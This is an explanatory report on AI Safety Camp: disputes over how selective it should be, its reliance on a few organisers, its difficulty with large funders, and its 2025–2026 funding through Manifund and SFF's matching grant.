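### Should the camp have been more selective?

Some people who were happy with the camp also wanted it to turn down more projects. Chris Leong, who had praised it at length on Manifund, thought newcomers were not yet good at judging which directions are worth pursuing. Leong argued that requiring a strong theory of impact from every project would help participants learn to think about impact themselves. Linsefors answered that the organisers already required a theory of impact that made sense. They disagreed about how strong the theory had to be, since a theory can make sense under plausible assumptions without being strong.

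Habryka assessed the camp for the Long-Term Future Fund, in what he thought was its 2023 edition, and found most of the projects weak. The camp was giving project leads a larger role, so he judged the leads and their teams directly. He was unexcited about almost all of them and thought the leads were noticeably worse than in earlier years. He considered funding only the teams he liked, but there were so few that he recommended against a grant. He thought he could learn little about this camp from Arb's findings on earlier ones.

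Looking at the leads makes sense because they have so much control. But if Habryka remembered the year correctly, this edition produced the AI Standards Lab, which may have been one of the few teams he liked. Still, a camp that relies on occasional successes can be worth funding even if most of its projects look poor. Bushnaq looked briefly at the AISC9 projects and was surprised that they seemed no worse on average than those in his own year, which established mentors had proposed.

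Linsefors told Chen that she didn't want to dismiss Habryka's view, but that it was one person's opinion. She was not surprised that people thought most of the projects were not that great, and expected them to disagree about which ones were good. She defended accepting every project that met the minimum standard, and believed this openness had produced both the projects Habryka liked and those he didn't. In the January 2024 discussion, she had responded to the risk of wasting participants' time by saying that they are adults, and that the organisers and leads give them enough information to decide for themselves.

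That is a lot to ask of people who are new to the field. A team of six puts in nearly 800 hours over three months, and a newcomer who chooses badly may not find out until much of that time has gone. But stricter selection would exclude some of the people the camp exists to help. Tristan Williams, who led a project at AISC9, probably lacked the experience to lead one at SPAR, a similar part-time programme with more established leads. The camp gave Williams a chance because of the project idea, and two team members later switched their focus to AI safety.

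Kwa objected that MATS had become more prestigious, so the camp should not expect to attract the best people. Linsefors agreed that the camp's average participant was less talented. But she argued that anyone who thinks only programmes like MATS are worth running must believe both that only top talent matters and that those programmes never reject anyone worth accepting. She was unsure about the first belief but thought the second was "kind of insane". Some camp participants later got into MATS, which suggests that its selection misses people, at least for a time.

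The former participant from Hungary raised a different objection: the weakest projects can put off good leads. Linsefors replied that the camp was not trying to attract well-known researchers, because they can find collaborators elsewhere. She also said that the organisers could help leads improve their projects if the camp were less understaffed. The $70,000 budget would have paid for this, among other things, so donors who held back because of weak projects also made the problem harder to fix.

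### Dependence on a few people

Chen had heard good things about Linsefors, was unsure what to make of her departure, and wondered whether organisers were leaving for lack of money while funders held back for lack of organisers. Linsefors said that she normally lost interest after running the same event a couple of times, that nothing was wrong with the camp, and that she would be sad if it ended. Bushnaq was somewhat worried about how the camp would do without her but thought Kralisch could fill the gap. Linsefors also vouched for Kralisch but warned that the camp needed three people at its current size.

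She was more concerned about what would happen without Ellen. In the LessWrong discussion, she argued that the camp needs at least one person committed to it for the long term. Without such a person, she estimated a 50% chance each year that it would end because nobody was there to run it. She considered herself too restless for that role, which Ellen had always filled, and it was too early to tell whether Kralisch would grow into it.

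At those odds, the camp would have a one in eight chance of lasting three more years and would run one more edition on average. If a committed organiser raised the yearly chance of survival to 80%, the average would be four, and a camp without Ellen would have to do four times as much good per edition to justify the change. The 80% is only an illustration, and the 50% is a guess by Linsefors, Ellen's friend and colleague. The guess counts in Ellen's favour only if the camp does good under his leadership, which Habryka doubted. Still, it shows that donors could not assume they would get the same camp with a less controversial organiser.

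Ellen, to whom some donors objected, was also the main fundraiser and had to ask those donors for money. Kralisch was still new, and Linsefors had stopped writing grant applications after 2021, when the Long-Term Future Fund agreed to pay JJ Hepburn's salary at AI Safety Support but not hers.

### Why did the large funders hold back?

Chen was "quite confused" that other donors were not more enthusiastic, and wondered whether the camp had declined or was just worse at fundraising. Ellen said this often confused the organisers too. In 2021 the camp had received $85,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund and $35,000 from another funder, but in other years it had to get by on very little.

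Linsefors blamed the shortage of money since FTX collapsed. She pointed out that Lightcone, the organisation behind LessWrong, was also short of funds although its work had not got worse. She also noted that Habryka had stopped recommending grants to the camp at about the time funding fell. SFF's feedback fits this explanation. One comment came from someone who called themselves "a big believer in this project". In the rest, SFF explained in general terms that it had about 100 projects to consider and that money was tighter since Open Philanthropy had stopped funding the rationalist community, the circle around LessWrong. Funders often soften a rejection, but SFF did support the camp in its 2025 round, according to Longterm Wiki's *General support of AI Safety Camp*.

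A shortage of money can't be the whole explanation, because funders with less money still choose what to cut. On the page for the tenth edition, the organisers reported that the same person had evaluated them for both SFF and the Long-Term Future Fund in the previous round. He had been too busy to look closely, but guessed that he was not very interested in most of the projects or in the area on restricting AI. Donors who saw both funders decline may have thought the two decisions were more independent than they were. The organisers also admitted that they had spent little time on networking or explaining their views to funders.

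Relations with Open Philanthropy, then the largest funder of AI safety work, were strained. Ellen had publicly criticised it for supporting AGI companies, including a $30 million grant to OpenAI. In 2024 he stood by the criticism but acknowledged that it had been "quite in your face" and had probably not helped. He also said that the camp did not fit the foundation's programmes, which favoured university courses and selective schemes for highly talented young people. In early 2023 the organisers sent the foundation only a brief application, to replace money from FTX, and were unsuccessful. Ellen had heard that another organisation had to choose research topics that the foundation's staff liked, and neither he nor Linsefors was willing to do that.

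The former participant from Hungary went further and suggested that Ellen's public stances made it politically impossible for Open Philanthropy to fund the camp. The head of the foundation's capacity-building team for this field, who had evaluated the camp, disagreed. This person said that the leaders' involvement in protests had played no part in the decision not to fund it, and that protests alone were unlikely to be a significant factor in decisions about any talent programme. The comment did not include the reasons for the decision.

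Bushnaq was inclined to ignore the usual funders. After talking to Linsefors, he believed they had been sceptical since before the first camp, when most people thought AI safety training programmes were unnecessary, and that they had been wrong "over and over and over again". The early scepticism does look mistaken, since many such programmes now exist. But the Long-Term Future Fund and SFF had paid for several editions, and Habryka still felt good about the Long-Term Future Fund's earlier grants. He complained that the camp had changed, so a good record before 2022 does not prove him wrong.

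The lack of explanation from funders was itself a problem for small donors. Kwa did not know why funders had declined, but put the chance that they had a good reason at more than 30%. The former participant from Hungary, who had met dozens of people at conferences who liked the camp, could not understand why it lacked money and thought somewhat less of it as a result. If enough people reason this way, a programme's lack of funding can become the main reason it stays unfunded.

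Linsefors was reluctant to redesign the camp around guesses about what funders wanted, because it had survived every year since 2017 by doing what its organisers thought best. She acknowledged that Ellen's image was making it harder to raise money, but said there would be no camp without him. Donors who worried about the association could give anonymously, as some had before. That would protect their reputations, but other hesitant donors would not learn that someone they trusted had looked at the camp and decided to fund it.

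## Did the eleventh edition run, and who paid for it?

AISC11 ran online from January to April 2026, apparently with two organisers. Private donors on Manifund kept the camp funded through early 2025, and later that year Jaan Tallinn promised a larger sum through SFF.

### The fundraiser

Remmelt Ellen judged from his email notifications that donations were coming in faster than a year earlier, and told Austin Chen so. But by 21 January 2025, with eleven days left, the appeal had raised only about $6,000, or 40% of its minimum. Ellen warned again that the organisers might move on if the appeal failed. He was open to letting anyone who gave more than $15,000, enough to meet the minimum alone, choose what to fund.

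The fundraiser succeeded. Donors must have pledged at least $15,000 by 1 February, or by an extended deadline like the one in 2024, because Manifund would otherwise have returned the pledges. It is unclear how much more they had pledged by then, because the $45,115 on Ellen's page includes gifts made months later. Someone gave $10 in about July 2025, and Lucius Bushnaq gave again in about November.

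Most of the money came from donors who did not explain their reasons on the page. The page lists 24 donations. The 12 donors who commented gave $8,760, including $5,500 from Bushnaq. The other donations, at most 12, came to more than $36,000, an average of at least $3,000. The public argument about the camp may therefore have had little to do with why it was funded.

The final total was $5,115 more than the organisers had requested to run a camp by themselves, but about $25,000 less than they needed for a third organiser. It was about a third less than the $65,500 they had raised on Manifund for AISC10. But they may not have had $40,000 when they decided to go ahead. If they kept to AISC10's calendar, project proposals were due in about September 2025. SFF's results were public by 17 September, when *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, so the organisers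 may already have known that more money was coming.

### SFF's $200,000

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $200,000 for AI Safety Camp's general support. That total includes a $20,000 speculation grant and a $110,000 matching pledge, which leaves $70,000 as an ordinary grant. The camp could therefore expect $90,000 regardless of what other donors gave, twice what it raised on Manifund.

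Twelve evaluators in the round each estimated how much good an extra dollar would do at each applicant, and software simulated how they would divide the money. Tallinn, the only funder, decided how far to defer to each evaluator and could adjust the final amounts. The process favours applicants that at least one evaluator is excited about over those that everyone mildly likes.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) put six evaluators in its Main Track and three in each of two special tracks. SFF's *S-Process Tracks* explains that it created the special tracks in 2024 for applications that specifically promote freedom or fairness. Any applicant who had received a speculation grant could also receive money from all three tracks, so the camp's small grant made it eligible for each. A simulated evaluator, which averaged the views of all twelve, also recommended some money.

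| Source of recommendation | SFF's estimate | Total recommended | For AI Safety Camp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main Track | $6–12 million | $14.97 million | $0 |
| Freedom Track | $2–4 million | $13.99 million | $200,000 |
| Fairness Track | $2–4 million | $1.80 million | $0 |
| Simulated average evaluator | none given | $3.58 million | $0 |

The camp's money all came from the Freedom Track of the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), though SFF did not necessarily see the camp as a project about freedom. SFF noted that evaluators had often crossed track boundaries, which made the distinctions less meaningful. More than a dozen other applicants also got all their money from this track. Its three evaluators directed an average of $4.7 million each, compared with $2.5 million in the Main Track, so an applicant with one enthusiastic supporter had a better chance in the Freedom Track.

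The camp got nothing from the Main Track, which still suggests that its support was narrow. MATS, the selective mentorship programme, had the opposite result, with $289,000 from the Main Track and nothing from the other two. But the zero doesn't necessarily mean that the Main Track's evaluators rejected the camp, because an evaluator who would have given it its first $50,000 has less reason to do so once someone else has provided it. Evaluators could also publicly disown a recommendation, as some did for two other organisations, but nobody did so for the camp.

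Two of the Freedom Track's three evaluators, Zvi Mowshowitz and Nell Watson, had publicly supported the camp. Mowshowitz had recommended it in his guide for donors. Watson had given $200 on Ellen's page and written that the camp had supported Watson's own AI safety projects over several editions. The third evaluator chose to remain anonymous.

This doesn't show that either of them recommended the grant, because SFF published totals for each track but not for each evaluator. Mowshowitz wrote in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* that he had again given low priority to talent development in the 2025 round because he expected others to favour it. He and Watson were also Freedom Track evaluators a year earlier, according to SFF's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024), and the camp received no main grant then.

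In SFF's 2021 round, evaluators declared possible conflicts of interest at the start and voted on them together. Anyone with a conflict could answer questions about the applicant but could not fund it. The 2025 announcement does not cover conflicts, so it is unclear whether the same rules applied or whether anyone declared a conflict involving the camp.

SFF's round came to $34.33 million, well above its estimate of $10–20 million. Ellen had asked donors to keep the organisers available until grantmakers had more money, and within nine months SFF did. It recommended funding for 89 organisations, with an average of about $386,000 each, almost twice what the camp got.

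SFF also recommended grants in this round for two projects that began at the camp. It recommended $328,000 for AI Standards Lab together with Holtman Systems Research, more than the camp itself got, and $66,000 for Modeling Cooperation, which came out of the third camp. Some of these grants also depended on matching. The grants add to the evidence that a few camp projects go on to win substantial support.

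### What the matching pledge required

Tallinn promised the camp a dollar for every dollar it raised from others by 31 March 2026, up to $110,000. Applicants to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) choose their matching rate and deadline, and SFF gives extra weight to those who ask for matching because their grants bring in outside money. According to SFF's *Matching grants for fundraising outside of the S-Process*, only money that arrives after the pledge is announced counts, so the donations that had saved the camp in early 2025 were not matched. SFF will pay part of the full match, but only if the match due for a quarter is at least $10,000.

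To claim the full pledge, the camp had to raise $110,000 in about six months, almost exactly what its last two Manifund fundraisers had brought in together. By late January 2026, $90,000 of the pledge remained, which suggests that the camp had raised about $20,000 in eligible gifts. If all of those came through the AISC11 page, donors had given only about $25,000 there before SFF's announcement. That would have been enough to keep Ellen and Kralisch on but not to run a full camp.

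For AISC11, the organisers planned to spend the matched money on stipends for people in low-income countries, reimbursements for teams and a $10,000 salary raise. The choice of stipends fit Linsefors's view of which ones were worth paying. The raise was modest. Even if each organiser received the full $10,000 on top of the planned $30,500, the total would cover less than six months at the $7,000 a month they had budgeted for AISC10.

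The camp does not seem to have hired a third organiser. Remmelt's Manifund profile names only Kralisch as a fellow coordinator, and the next appeal listed an additional organiser among the things more money would pay for.

### The 2026 camp

AI Safety Camp posted a call for project leads on the Effective Altruism Forum, asking for a project idea and "some research experience". Applications to join a team closed on 23 November 2025. The Applied Cognitive Oversight Tracker's *AI Safety Camp 11 (AISC11)*, an outside listing, gives the dates as 10 January to 27 April 2026 and counts 27 public projects. Teams were to meet weekly and present their work at an online conference at the end.

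The projects were as varied as in earlier years, from campaigns to pause AI to research on what happens inside AI models. The first project in AI Safety Camp's announcement was Dr Waku's plan for a YouTube channel of short videos. Ananthi Al Ramiah led a team that studied how to design mass movements for safe AI. A group called Groundless recruited for three projects. One, *Autostructures*, was about designing infrastructure for a period when AI is very cheap and fast but still only moderately intelligent. *AI 2037* explored the claim that AI will continue to struggle to have integrity.

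The organisers say that Kralisch accepted 19 of 31 proposals and that the number of Stop/Pause AI projects doubled to ten. That makes 29 projects, two more than the public count. Some may have dropped out or stayed off the public list, but the organisers' figures don't show whether they did.

Whichever total is used, more than a third of the projects were now in the Stop/Pause area, up from about 16% at AISC10. Donors who disliked this work, as Chen did, had been right to wonder whether it would grow. Ellen had at least been open with Chen about hoping it would.

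Kralisch turned down 12 of 31 proposals, or 39%, which is relevant to the complaint that the camp lets in almost anything. At AISC9, the organisers had rejected only a fifth of the proposals outside Ellen's area. This suggests that selection had become stricter, even with only two organisers, although the two groups of proposals may have differed in quality. The organisers also hosted slightly more than the 25 projects they had promised for $40,000.

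If the teams were as large as those at AISC10, about 160 people took part besides the leads, but the actual number is unclear. One of them, Erik Leklem, commented on Ellen's page for the next camp while working on Al Ramiah's project. He was leaving a US government career that had included national security and AI governance to work full-time in AI safety, and said the camp had been a big part of that decision. This is encouraging for the talent funnel argument, but Leklem was leaving government, while Ellen and Mowshowitz had hoped for placements in government and other institutions.

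There is little else to judge the edition by so far. After AISC10, AI Safety Camp published a list of what each team produced, and reported that projects had led to papers, community resources, grants and full-time jobs. No such list has turned up for AISC11, nor has an independent assessment like Arb's. Evidence about careers will take longer, since Arb looked for publications that appeared years after people attended.

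### The appeal for a twelfth edition

Ellen was already asking for money for AISC12 when AISC11 began. The new Manifund page had a minimum of $20,000, a goal of $90,000 and a closing date of 6 March 2026. Funding up to $126,000 would pay for the organisers' salaries and project support, including as much as $1,000 per project for tools and computing. With between $126,000 and $180,000, the camp could plan further ahead, and the organisers would try to hire another person if they raised the full $180,000.

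These totals make sense only if they include SFF's money. If donors gave $90,000 and SFF matched it, the camp would have $180,000, and $63,000 in donations would be enough for the lower budget. That budget was about twice the $61,000 planned for the previous year's bare-bones camp, AISC11. Some of the increase was for tools and computing, which would take at most $27,000 if there were 27 projects again. That would leave at least $99,000 for running the camp, which was probably more realistic, since AISC10 had cost about $113,000 without stipends. Stipends no longer had a separate budget.

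Ellen also promised to examine applicants' research assumptions more rigorously, so that participants would develop better research intuitions while learning by doing. This partly met Chris Leong's request for stronger theories of impact. In the same appeal, Ellen said the organisers were looking into incubating projects in neglected areas, "particularly for slowing down AI development". The appeal therefore strengthened the case for giving among donors who wanted better projects, but weakened it among those who objected to the advocacy.

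The matching deadline put some pressure on the fundraiser. For a donation to be matched, the camp had to receive the money by 31 March, and the donor had to email the organisers a receipt and let SFF contact them. A pledge still waiting for the Manifund minimum on that date would not count. Small donors may also have overlooked the camp because Mowshowitz marked its funding need as "Low" in his 2025 guide, meaning that less than about $250,000 would probably be enough. A commenter on the guide pointed out that a small organisation could get this label even if it was about to close.

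In late January 2026, with 41 days left, the page had no pledges. Leklem later mentioned contributing. The forum version of the appeal listed $50,000 in remaining matching funds, while the Manifund version listed $90,000. If the forum figure is more recent, the camp had raised another $40,000 in eligible gifts, though not necessarily through Manifund. The final total is unclear.

No announcement of a 2027 edition has turned up either. The organisers would normally have recruited teams in autumn 2026 for a camp starting in January. They may have changed the schedule or announced the camp somewhere less visible, so the lack of an announcement does not show that they have cancelled it.
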